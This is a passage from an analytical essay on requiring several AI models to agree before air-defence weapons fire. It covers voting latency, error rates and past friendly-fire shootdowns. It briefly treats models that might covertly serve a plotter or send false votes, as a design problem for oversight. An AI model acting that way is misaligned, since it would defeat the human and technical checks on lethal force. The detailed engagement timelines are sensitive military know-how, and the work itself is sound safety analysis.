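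If Phalanx can open fire at one nautical mile, a missile travelling at 900 m/s will reach the ship about two seconds later. A one-second vote just before firing would use up half that time. The gun fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, so it would lose 50 to 75 rounds, and the remaining shots would hit the missile dangerously close to the ship.

The models could vote much earlier if they used the ship's other sensors. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) describe a test aboard USS Whidbey Island in June 1993 that combined the Phalanx radars with the ship's air-search radar, an infrared sensor and a receiver that picks up enemy radar signals. The combined tracks fed a system that controlled both the gun and a short-range missile through doctrine. Phalanx can evidently work as part of a larger system, which might also be able to withhold permission to fire. If the models began voting when an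 incoming missile was five nautical miles away, they would have about eight seconds before it came within the gun's range if it flew at 900 m/s, and about 25 seconds if it flew at 300 m/s.

Even then, an automatic vote might defeat part of the purpose of Phalanx. The gun is meant to be an independent last defence that works when the other sensors have missed a missile or the network has broken down, and it cannot be independent if it needs permission from that network to fire.

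### The same automation in two services

Aegis and Patriot automate much the same work, but the Navy and the Army taught their crews to treat the automation differently. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do this by hand even in an automatic mode. The Navy's 1991 training manual warned crews that the IFF equipment might be faulty. If an aircraft did not answer an IFF signal, they were to send as many aircraft as possible to investigate, but if time was short they had to assume it was an enemy.

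The Army put more trust in the software. By 2002, its guidance had made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, reversing its 1984 advice. Kahn and colleagues argue that this guidance, repetitive training and the system's reputation from the 1991 war produced automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. They add that in some of the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the mistaken engagement.

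*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), an Army Research Laboratory report, explains why a person in that position may be a poor check. Automation turns operators into supervisors. Because they no longer handle each engagement themselves, they tend to lose track of the situation and their skills decay, yet they have to step in when the situation is most critical. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

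Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. In Hawley's account, the Army reduced the experience and training of Patriot crews after the 1991 war, just as it came to rely more on the automatic mode. After 2003, the Army added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But training did not get much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient.

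This comparison does not establish that the Navy's approach is safer. It rests on a handful of accidents, and in the worst of them the Vincennes, a Navy ship whose crew were trained to rely on their own judgement, shot down Flight 655. The two services also face different conditions. Ding (2024), in the *Texas National Security Review*, puts more weight on how the software was developed. Ding does not deny that people made mistakes in using the systems, but argues that choices by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to both the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents. If so, better training would have fixed only part of the problem.

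Still, the Patriot experience suggests that operators in semi-automatic mode don't always consider a target carefully. Some will think for 30 seconds, and others will press the button as soon as the computer recommends firing.

### Where a vote would fit

In semi-automatic mode, the models can work while the operator decides whether to approve a shot. Suppose the operator takes *P* seconds to decide and the models take *V* seconds to agree. If the operator has to wait for the models before starting, permission takes *P* + *V* seconds. If they start together, permission takes the longer of the two times, so the vote adds a delay only when *V* is greater than *P*.

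If the models take three seconds to vote while the operator takes ten seconds to review the target, the vote adds no delay. Bertuccelli's rough figure for verifying and identifying a Patriot target was ten to 60 seconds, so the vote would usually finish before the operator did. But if the operator approves every recommendation after one second, the same vote adds two seconds. The vote is most likely to cause a delay where the human check is weakest, which is also where another check would be most useful.

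The order also matters because an operator who already knows that three models have agreed will find it even harder to disagree with them. The system could hide the models' answer until the operator has decided, and then fire only if both approved. This would keep the human judgement separate and would add no time as long as the models finished first.

In automatic mode, no human deliberates before the weapon fires, so the models can't use that time to vote. The software compares a track with preset limits on things like speed, height and distance, which takes a computer almost no time. A vote would add a step to this single chain of software, and that step would probably take longer than the rest of the decision combined. Unless the models started before the track met the criteria, the battery would lose the full *V* seconds.

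A vote would also reverse what happens when nobody answers. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level five, a computer acts if the operator approves, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. At level six, which is close to Patriot's automatic mode, it acts unless the operator vetoes within a limited time. A battery in automatic mode therefore keeps firing if its operator faints. Under concurrence, a model that crashed or lost its data link would count as a refusal, and with a unanimous rule the battery would stop. A designer trying to prevent a coup would want this, but it is a serious weakness during a missile attack.

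The simplest way to add the vote to Aegis would be to write it into the doctrine statement as one more condition that a track has to meet. This would be enough to catch honest mistakes, but it would do little to stop someone plotting to misuse the weapon, because anyone with the authority to edit the statement could delete the condition. Stopping such a person would require a lock that the crew could not change, such as one in the launcher.

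In 2003, Patriot commanders kept launchers on standby so that the software could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire, which gave them what Hawley calls a "second look". This crude check failed when an officer ordered the launchers back to ready, meaning only to prepare, and the software fired at once. A lock that blocks firing until the models vote would need to keep "ready to fire" separate from "permission to fire".

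The delay also depends on what the models vote on. Suppose a captain sets the Auto-Special criteria so broadly that they cover an airliner on its normal route. If the models only check whether the aircraft meets the criteria, they will all correctly answer yes, and the ship will shoot it down. Rechecking the criteria would therefore be nearly useless, although it would take almost no time. The models could catch the captain's mistake by judging independently whether the aircraft was a threat, but this would take more time, since they might have to compare its path with flight schedules, check its radar signals or watch it for longer.

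## How long several models take to agree

Three AI models can agree in a few hundredths of a second or in half a minute, depending mainly on how much text each has to generate before it answers.

The delay that a vote adds, *V*, is the sum of four times. The evidence has to reach the models (*d*), the models have to compute their answers, the answers have to reach the component that releases the weapon (*e*), and that component has to count them (*t*). If *n* models run side by side on separate computers and all of them must approve, the vote waits for the slowest:

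*V* = *d* + max(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *cₙ*) + *e* + *t*

Here *c*₁ is the first model's computing time, *c*₂ the second's, and so on. If the models take turns on one computer, their times add up:

*V* = *d* + (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *cₙ*) + *e* + *t*

If three models take one, two and eight seconds to compute, unanimous approval would take eight seconds when they run in parallel and 11 when they run in sequence. If only two of the three must approve, a parallel system could finish after two seconds, provided the two faster models both approve. Under a unanimity rule, the system must wait for every model before it permits firing, but it can refuse as soon as any one model does.

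Counting the votes takes almost no time, since an ordinary processor can check the digital signatures on three short messages in less than a millisecond. Getting new sensor data can take much longer, depending on the sensor. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second supplies a new one every 33 milliseconds (ms), but a radar antenna that turns 15 times a minute scans the same object only once every four seconds. If one model needs another radar scan before it can decide, the whole vote may have to wait for it.

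### The slowest voter

Suppose each of *n* models independently misses its deadline with probability *p*. All of them are on time with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a unanimous vote is late with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If each model is late 1 percent of the time, a unanimous vote is late 2.97 percent of the time with three models and 4.9 percent with five.

A two-of-three quorum is late only when at least two of the models are late, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. With the same 1 percent, that is about 0.03 percent, a hundredth of the rate for unanimity. If the deadline is so tight that each model misses it more than half the time (*p* > 1/2), the quorum is on time less often than a single model would be.

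Suppose each model takes *m* seconds on average, and the times follow an exponential distribution, which means that an unfinished computation is equally likely to finish in the next instant however long it has already run. With three models running, the first finishes after *m*/3 seconds on average, the second *m*/2 seconds later, and the last *m* seconds after that. A unanimous vote therefore takes 1.83*m* seconds on average, while a two-of-three vote takes 0.83*m*, which is faster than one model alone.

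The exponential distribution overstates the time a quorum saves, because it allows a model to finish almost instantly, while real computations have a minimum time. *Efficient Redundancy Techniques for Latency Reduction in Cloud Systems* (2015) cites evidence that real computing times are roughly a fixed minimum plus an exponential part. If the minimum is 0.8 seconds and the random part averages 0.2 seconds, one model takes 1.0 second on average, a unanimous vote of three takes 1.17 seconds, and a quorum of two out of three takes 0.97 seconds. The voting rule then makes little difference to the average and mainly affects how often a vote runs very late.

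### When the same thing slows every model

These calculations assume that the models' delays are independent, but models that share equipment will often be slow at the same time. Suppose each model is still late 1 percent of the time, and about half of those delays come from a shared fault that stalls all three.

| Cause of the delays | One model late | Unanimous vote of three late | Two-of-three vote late |
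|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1% | 2.97% | 0.03% |
| About half shared | 1% | 1.99% | 0.51% |
| All shared | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Sharing makes the unanimous vote late less often, because the delays overlap, but it makes the quorum late 17 times as often. A quorum is fast because it can proceed without one slow model, which doesn't help when all of them are slow. *Non-Asymptotic Delay Bounds for (k,l) Fork-Join Systems and Multi-Stage Fork-Join Networks* (2015), a mathematical study of parallel servers, similarly finds a significant advantage in giving one task to two servers when their delays are independent, and contrasts this with delays that affect both in the same way.

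The most obvious cause of a shared delay is running all the models on one computer. For *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson*, Chakraborty, Tavernier and colleagues (2025) ran copies of an image classifier on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other machines in the field. With one or two copies running, each took 1 to 2 ms to process its input. With four copies, each took about 30 times as long, and with eight, about 70 times. The computer had three processor cores for heavy work, so four copies had to take turns and spent much of their time waiting. This implies that three copies would still have run quickly, so a three-model vote could pass its tests and then become many times slower when somebody installed one more program.

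Large language models slow down under load too. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) sent bursts of requests to Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on a single graphics processor. The share of answers with reasoning that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79.2 percent in bursts of eight requests to 1.4 percent in bursts of 56. Answers without reasoning were only seven tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), but their average time rose from 2.6 seconds to 14.2. The processor was producing three times as much text in total, so a test of its overall output would have shown an improvement. A battery that used one machine to judge 56 tracks at once could face similar delays.

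Separate computers solve this problem but add weight and use more power. A Jetson AGX Thor, a larger machine in the same family, draws 40 to 130 watts. Three of them would hardly matter on a destroyer but could seriously burden a small drone. The models would probably still share a sensor, a power supply and a network.

### Small models on field computers

Object detectors, which find and label things in an image, are fast enough for almost any engagement. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) describes a fruit detector that takes about 6.2 ms per image on a Jetson Orin Nano Super. It processed 67 to 75 images a second, or about 14 ms each, including the time to prepare the image and interpret the output.

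A more flexible detector can be far slower. *Benchmarking Edge Inference Strategies for Deep Learning Models in Industrial Machine Vision* (Gomez Fernandez, Mendez-Rial and colleagues, 2026) reports times for two detectors on a Jetson AGX Orin. YOLOv8, which recognises a fixed list of objects, took 10.57 ms. Grounding DINO, which looks for whatever a written phrase describes, took 1,083 ms on a somewhat larger image. On the Jetson's general-purpose processor instead of its graphics processor, Grounding DINO took at least 13.6 seconds. A vote that depended on this model would therefore take over ten seconds longer if the graphics processor failed.

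Models that answer in words are slow for a different reason. They write one token at a time, and for each token the processor normally must read all the model's parameters from memory. *You Only Look Multiple Times* (2026) calculates the minimum time for a two-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia T4, a graphics card that reads 320 gigabytes a second. The language part of the model occupies 3.44 gigabytes, so each token takes at least 10.8 ms and a 52-token caption at least 559 ms.

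The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of a large model's speed in the field. A model with 70 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, occupies 35 gigabytes. The Jetson AGX Thor reads 273 gigabytes a second, so each token would take at least 128 ms. At that rate, 200 tokens of reasoning, or roughly a paragraph, would take about 26 seconds. Some large models use only part of their parameters for each token and would be quicker.

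A vote needs only one token, for yes or no. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) describes a small drone-guidance model that takes 51 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin to choose a single action and 150 to 165 ms to write a sentence. The model spends nearly all of the 51 ms reading the image and the instructions, and each further token adds only 1.4 ms. If the models also had to read a long order, the reading would take longer.

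*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the number of steps matters more than the size of the model. It timed 18 robot-control models on the Jetson AGX Thor, and the times ranged from 77 ms to 6.3 seconds. Differences in size explained only 9 percent of the variation. Two models with 3.1 and 3.8 billion parameters differed in speed by a factor of 53, mainly because the slower one wrote out its actions as 208 tokens. Better software made one model 7.2 times faster. For another, it raised the share of total time spent preparing the input from 12 to 39 percent, so speeding up only the model soon makes another step the bottleneck.

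### Large models and models that reason

The largest models usually run in data centres, and measurements of their speed include delays from the connection and the provider's systems. Barazandeh and colleagues timed several of Anthropic's Claude models on simulated laboratory decisions, such as whether to accept or reject a sample of optical fibre. Claude Haiku 5.5 took a median of 0.88 seconds when it answered directly and 2.06 seconds when it could reason first. In an earlier part of the study, the slowest 1 percent of the answers it reasoned about first took at least 8.6 seconds, or 14.2 seconds at a higher effort setting.

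Two stronger models that reasoned before answering took much longer over hard decisions than easy ones. The median time rose from 2.8 to 7.8 seconds for Opus 5.5 and from 1.3 to 10.2 seconds for Fable 5.1. On the hard decisions, Opus chose the best action 88 percent of the time and Fable 60 percent. Models that answered directly chose it only 17 to 28 percent of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, because the researchers had picked decisions that two simple rules of thumb both got wrong.

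Barazandeh and colleagues also found that a deadline tends to exclude the best answers. When Haiku was allowed to reason and given 2.1 seconds, 45 percent of its answers arrived in time. The late answers improved on rejecting the sample by about five times as much, on average, as the on-time ones. Haiku had given nearly all the on-time answers without reasoning.

A vote would make this worse. If three models each had an independent 45 percent chance of answering within 2.1 seconds, all three would be on time in 9 percent of cases. At least two would be on time in 43 percent, slightly less often than one model alone. The delays would probably not be independent, since both Opus and Fable slowed down on hard decisions. An ambiguous track could slow every reasoning model at once, even if each had its own computer, and another opinion is most useful on ambiguous tracks.

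These were laboratory decisions with a known best answer, and all the hosted models came from one company. The times are still a reasonable guide to how long current models take to work through a short problem. Anthropic sells a faster version of Opus at twice the price per token, and it delivered the most value of any configuration in the study when the deadline was four seconds or longer.

Researchers are also trying to teach models to manage their own time. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) found that existing ways of limiting a model's reasoning did not work for both tight and loose deadlines, and concluded that real-time tasks needed two models, one to react and one to plan. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) described a method of training a single model to decide when to stop reasoning and act. Its performance held up as time pressure increased, while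 the alternatives got worse. The test used a small model in simple two-dimensional games and measured time in tokens, so its performance against a real clock is unknown.

### Getting the votes to the weapon

If the models are on the same ship as the weapon, a cable can carry their votes in a millisecond or so. Spreading them across several ships or aircraft makes it harder for one person to tamper with all of them, but then the votes have to travel by radio.

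Distance rarely causes much delay. A radio signal covers 300 km in a millisecond, and a relay through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 km up, takes a quarter of a second. Waiting for a turn to transmit often takes longer. Link 16, the main network on which NATO forces share tracks, divides each second into 128 time slots and assigns them to users in advance. Each user has to know when its own slots come up (Sorroche, 2005, *Tactical Digital Information Link-Technical Advice and Lexicon for Enabling Simulation (TADIL-TALES)*). Units nominally report their positions every 12 seconds. In practice, "real time" on such networks means within 20 seconds, according to Defense.info's *Data Links for an Integrated Distributed Force*.

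If each voter had one slot every 12 seconds, it would wait six seconds on average to send its answer. With three voters in randomly placed slots, the last approval would go out after nine seconds on average, about as long as some crews in the Red Sea had to decide. If a network planner gave each voter ten slots a second, the average wait for the last vote would fall to 75 ms, but the three voters would take up 30 of the 128 slots available each second, nearly a quarter of the capacity, and most of those slots would be empty.

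Other networks are much faster. According to the National Academies, weapons-control messages must arrive within milliseconds to tens of seconds, depending on the message. The shortest deadlines apply to the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a Navy network that lets ships shoot down missiles using each other's radar data. A vote between ships would need a similar link.

In the simplest arrangement, each model sends its answer once, directly to the weapon's lock. If the models must first agree among themselves, they need several rounds of messages. *SWARM+* (Thareja, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which software agents at different sites decide which of them will take a computing job. One agent proposes itself, the others announce whether they accept, and then they all confirm that enough have accepted. With 110 agents, choosing a job took about a second.

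The system assumes that an agent may crash but will never send false messages. Requiring the models to agree is partly a defence against a model that secretly serves a plotter, so a scheme in which the models negotiate would need further precautions against false messages.

Discussion is the slowest option because the models have to exchange messages and compute new answers in every round. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) finds that the time a debate takes grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds. In *Beyond Single Models* (2025), three small language models debated whether a request was ambiguous. They took 22.5 to 28.1 seconds on average, or roughly 14 seconds a round, and failed to agree in 10 to 18 percent of cases, depending on which model led the debate. Newer hardware would run these old models faster, but they would still need the extra rounds.

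*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares debate with a plain vote. On average across five kinds of task, a small model working alone took five minutes per job, which was usually 100 problems. Collecting nine separate answers and choosing the most common took 12 minutes, and a debate took 20 without being more accurate. For a weapon, a single round of separate votes is therefore better than a debate.

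### Voting in reactors and aircraft

Engineers have used voting in safety-critical machinery for decades, and it is quick. A nuclear reactor has several sets of sensors, each of which can signal for a shutdown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* describes a design with four divisions, in which signals from any two shut the reactor down.

One of the operating limits that the NRC publishes for individual plants requires the protection system to respond within 50 ms. This limit covers the whole vote, from when a sensor's contact opens to when the contacts that trigger the shutdown have opened. Other plants have longer limits. A table from NRC (1990) allows 0.40 seconds after a reactor's power rises too high and 0.90 seconds after its pressure does. Another NRC table allows between 0.58 and 1.35 seconds, depending on the signal. These longer limits probably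 include the sensor's own response time.

Flight control computers have to vote continuously. In one experimental system for a UH-1H helicopter, four independent computers each calculated how to move the controls, and a voter combined their answers every 50 ms. According to NASA, the Space Shuttle's designers first planned for the system to compare duplicate signals, discard any that differed too much from the others and take the middle value. This rule needs only a few comparisons, but managing the duplicate equipment turned out to be "extremely complex and troublesome".

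A reactor's protection system is fast because each voter only has to check, for example, whether a pressure is above a limit. This requires no interpretation, and most of the delay comes from sensors and switches. An AI model has to work out what an object is, or what an order means, before it can vote. A weapon could use the same kind of voting circuit as a reactor and still wait ten seconds for the models' answers.

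Reactor designers also have an easier choice when a voter fails. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* explains that a failed sensor counts as a vote to shut down. A needless shutdown is expensive but safe, so the system never has to wait for a failed sensor. A battery under attack has no equally safe default, because holding fire may let the missile through.

### Which models fit

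The table below combines these measurements with the engagements described earlier. It assumes that the models run side by side on separate computers and vote once, except in the last row, and that a fast local network carries the votes.

| Voters | Approximate time to agree | An engagement that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Small image detectors | 10–20 ms | A grenade fired at a tank from 100 m, which arrives in 0.4 s |
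| Small vision-language models giving a one-token answer | 50–100 ms | A missile within range of a ship's close-in gun, about 2 s away |
| Large models answering directly | 1–2 s | A ballistic missile in the Red Sea, with 9–15 s to decide |
| Large models that reason about a hard case | 8–10 s, sometimes longer | A subsonic sea-skimming missile, with about 72 s to decide |
| Small language models that debate | 20–30 s | A propeller drone, with nearly 8 minutes |

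Reasoning models might just agree in time to fire at the faster sea-skimming missile in the earlier example. That missile left 19 seconds to decide, so the crew and the rest of the system would have to need less than nine. There would be no time for a second shot. If the ship's models had to send their votes over a link with one slot every 12 seconds, even the fastest detectors would often be too late.

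When more interceptors can make up for a delay, the number needed depends on which models vote. Under the earlier estimate for ten solid-fuel missiles, a one-second vote during a missile's boost phase would require about 360 more interceptors in orbit, while a 20 ms vote would require about seven. Small detectors could vote in 20 ms, but they could establish little more than that a rocket had taken off.

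The same difficulty affects the protection against a coup. A detector takes in an image and returns a label. It could block some unlawful shots, for instance by recognising a bus where the operator reported a missile launcher. But it cannot read an order, so if a general sent armed drones against a parliament, the detector might identify the building correctly and approve the shot. Judging the order requires a model that can read it, consider who gave it and recognise that something unusual is happening. A small language model could read a short order in well under a second, but it may not judge it well. Large reasoning models are better suited to the task, but they take ten seconds over a hard case.

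Combining detectors with a large reasoning model does not solve this problem. If two detectors and a large model must all approve, the decision takes as long as the large model needs. If any two of the three are enough, the weapon will fire on the detectors' approval before the large model has finished processing the order.

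## What agreement would prevent and what it would let through

Requiring more AI models to approve a shot affects a battery's errors as well as its speed. It generally means fewer false engagements, such as firing on friendly forces, but more leakers (threats that get through the defense).

Suppose each of three models correctly classifies a real threat 98 percent of the time and misclassifies a friend as a threat 1 percent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one model's mistake does not make another's more likely. If all three must agree before the battery fires, it has a 94.1 percent chance (0.98³) of engaging a real threat and a one-in-a-million chance (0.01³) of firing on a friend.

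Under a two-of-three quorum, the chance of approval is 99.9 percent for threats and about 3 in 10,000 for friends, according to the formula used earlier for late votes. The last column of the table assumes that a fifth of each model's mistakes about friends have a cause that misleads all three models.

| Rule | Threats engaged | Friends fired on per million, errors independent | Friends fired on per million, a fifth of errors shared |
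|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 98% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two of three | 99.9% | 298 | about 2,190 |
| Unanimity | 94.1% | 1 | about 2,000 |

If the errors are independent, a weapon that requires the quorum fires on fewer friends and misses fewer threats than one that relies on a single model. A weapon that requires unanimity almost never fires on a friend, but it misses nearly three times as many threats as one that relies on a single model.

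### When the models make the same mistake

If the models share a fifth of their errors, unanimity becomes 2,000 times worse at protecting friends. Every model then mistakes the same 0.2 percent of friends for threats, and no voting rule can protect them. Adding models does not help, because even with ten, a weapon requiring a unanimous vote would still fire on 2 friends in 1,000 and would engage only 82 percent of threats.

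Separate development reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. Each program decided whether a simple missile defence should launch an interceptor. In one million test cases, there were 1,255 in which two or more programs failed, far more than independent errors would explain. The programmers had evidently found the same parts of the problem hard.

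AI models from different companies may have even more in common, because their developers train them on much of the same material. Recordings of real enemy missiles are scarce, so several developers might have to train their models on the same few.

The better voting rule also depends on how many friends the models have to judge for each threat. Suppose losing a friendly aircraft and letting a missile through are equally bad. With a fifth of the errors shared, switching from the quorum to unanimity would save about 190 more friends per million but miss about 58 more threats per thousand. Unanimity would then be better only if the models judged more than about 300 friends for every threat. A ship facing a barrage with few aircraft nearby would be better off with the quorum.

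The 98 and 1 percent figures are invented. Past shootdowns give a better idea of how often errors are shared, because investigators have often established which information was wrong and who had better information at the time. No AI models voted in these cases, so it is a matter of judgement what they would have decided.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The other nine of the 11 American Patriot engagements in the campaign were successful, all against Iraqi missiles.

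The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Defense Secretary, found three main shortcomings:

- The IFF system performed "very poorly", as it already had in many training exercises.
- Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft did not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

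Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired only nine missiles at areas that Patriot was defending. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries could have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could cause a shootdown. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, which is far below the 1 percent in the worked example. That 1 percent is therefore plausible only for the few aircraft that other checks have failed to clear.

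The battery that hit the Tornado was unusually isolated. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry also found that the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were much broader than Iraq's weapons required, and that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

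A second model with the same radar data might well have disagreed here, because the fault was in how the software interpreted the track. Hawley notes that earlier tests had already shown that Patriot tended to misclassify aircraft. A developer who knew this could have trained a model to check for such errors, but one who followed the Army's broad criteria would have built in the same fault. A model with data from a radar aircraft could probably have recognised a Tornado on its way home. Even a large reasoning model would have needed no more than a minute.

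The F/A-18 is a harder case because a second model that started from the same false missile track would probably have approved the shot. A model that examined the original radar echoes might have found a problem. Data from early-warning satellites would have been a better check, because the satellites detect the heat of a missile launch and there had been no launch. It is less clear how much time there was for a check, since the software fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

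### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet after both crew members had ejected. The other passed a plane-length or two behind a second jet. The cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. The Gettysburg had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's IFF equipment was not working properly, and the Washington Times (2025) reported that a new watch had just taken over without learning of the fault. Marine Corps Times reported that the Link 16 network had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening. Observers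 on the ship thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

Other people in the group had better information. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the strike group's lawyer saw friendly tracks where the Gettysburg had reported a missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, an officer responsible for monitoring the fight, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles long before then, within about a minute of each other.

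Under concurrence, nobody would have had to give that order. A model on the carrier with access to the friendly tracks could have withheld its approval, which would have prevented the ship from firing. This would have been most useful for the second shot, because the radio warning and the first explosion were new evidence that something was wrong.

The Gettysburg's own data might also have been enough to identify the jets. The investigation concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given everything available to the captain, and The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have identified them as friendly. A model could have taken into account, for example, that an aircraft approaching a carrier might be about to land. But without information that the IFF equipment was faulty, it might have treated the lack of a friendly reply as evidence of an enemy, as a person might.

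A shared fault such as the IFF problem could defeat a vote among ships. A Navy official told reporters that the Navy found the underlying software problem "across the board", not only on cruisers, so models from three companies on three ships could all have received bad IFF data. A radar aircraft overhead might not have helped, since TWZ reports that its radar was having problems too. The Gettysburg had also reduced its own radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and did not restore it until shortly before the shots.

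The accounts do not include the time between the first identification and the first shot. Waiting would probably have done no harm, since the target was a returning jet. But the crew believed it was a missile, and they had reason to worry because the Houthis had attacked the strike group that night.

### Two airliners

In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after its crew mistook the airliner for a descending F-14 fighter. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared with the military. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the plane climbing. A model that read the Aegis track directly would have had a good reason to dissent, but one that relied on the crew's spoken reports would have repeated their mistake.

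A separate observer, the captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, had concluded that the aircraft was not a threat. The US Navy's investigation found that the captain of the Vincennes had a little under four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. A vote among any of the AI models described earlier could have finished in that time, though the frigate would have needed a way to send its answer.

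Iran made a similar mistake in January 2020, when one of its air-defence units shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after take-off from Tehran, killing 176 people. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. The operator had ten seconds to decide and fired without the required approval from a superior, whom he could not reach.

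Iranian civil aviation investigators later said that the crew had moved the battery and failed to realign its radar. By their account, the radar's directions were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching from another direction. Canada, many of whose citizens were on board, rejected Iran's account as misleading and superficial. The details remain uncertain because Iran controlled most of the evidence.

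If the account is right, several models using this radar would all have placed the airliner in the wrong part of the sky. Its speed and steady climb might still have counted against identifying it as a threat, because those readings did not depend on the radar's alignment. A model with the airport's departure list or the airliner's transponder signal would have had much stronger evidence against firing.

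The battery already had an approval rule, but nothing physically prevented the operator from firing without approval. A lock on the launcher would have saved the airliner. It would also have prevented the operator from firing at a real cruise missile while communications were down. Ten seconds would have been enough for the faster models but probably not for the slower ones. The supposed deadline was also part of the mistake, since an airliner leaving the airport posed no danger to the battery.

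### Kuwait in 2026

On 2 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. No public account has yet established what went wrong.

CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in the first official statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), and did not identify the weapon. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* suggested it was a Patriot operated by Kuwait. But Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cited press reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter might have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. Newdick's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) reported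 that unverified video also pointed to a fighter and showed a daylight attack at close range.

The uncertainty remains. *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* (Laird) still describes operators who misread a crowded radar picture. *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), updated in October, lists the aircraft as lost to friendly fire but gives no cause. As recently as 6 December, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) again attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences.

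If the shots came from a fighter, a model connected to a camera might have recognised an F-15E at that range, and an image detector could have done so in a few hundredths of a second. A refusal after the first shot would still have saved two of the three aircraft. Data from American controllers would probably have been better than camera images, because the controllers should have known where their own jets were.

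However, the value of separate data depends on where the mistake began. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that ground controllers might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, though he found even this barely plausible. If they did, a model that relied on their tracks would probably have approved the shot. Newdick also considers whether the Kuwaiti pilot fired deliberately, which Newdick finds hard to believe. A vote could have helped in that case too, since the models would have checked the target whatever the pilot intended.

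If a Patriot fired, the incident would be more like the 2003 incidents. Another model might have caught a classification error, but not a false track that every model received. Without a record of what the operators saw, nobody can say whether they had time for a vote.

In another shootdown during the war, on 4 December 2026, an American aircraft fired on an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot survived. Slayton (2026) reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that Iranian drones and missiles had just threatened ships and American forces in the area. The investigation has only begun, so we cannot yet tell whether another model would have helped.

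### Separate data depends on a working link

In most of these cases, a model with its own source of information would have been more likely to disagree than another model given the same data. At least one model should therefore use a different sensor, even if the models come from different developers. Preferably, that sensor should not share the weapon's IFF equipment or tracking software.

That model will usually need a communications link, and links often fail in war. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked its communications equipment, the Gettysburg had trouble with Link 16, and the Iranian operator reportedly could not reach a superior. If all the models had to agree, a missing vote would have prevented all three mistaken attacks. It would also have left the Patriot battery unable to fire at an Iraqi missile.

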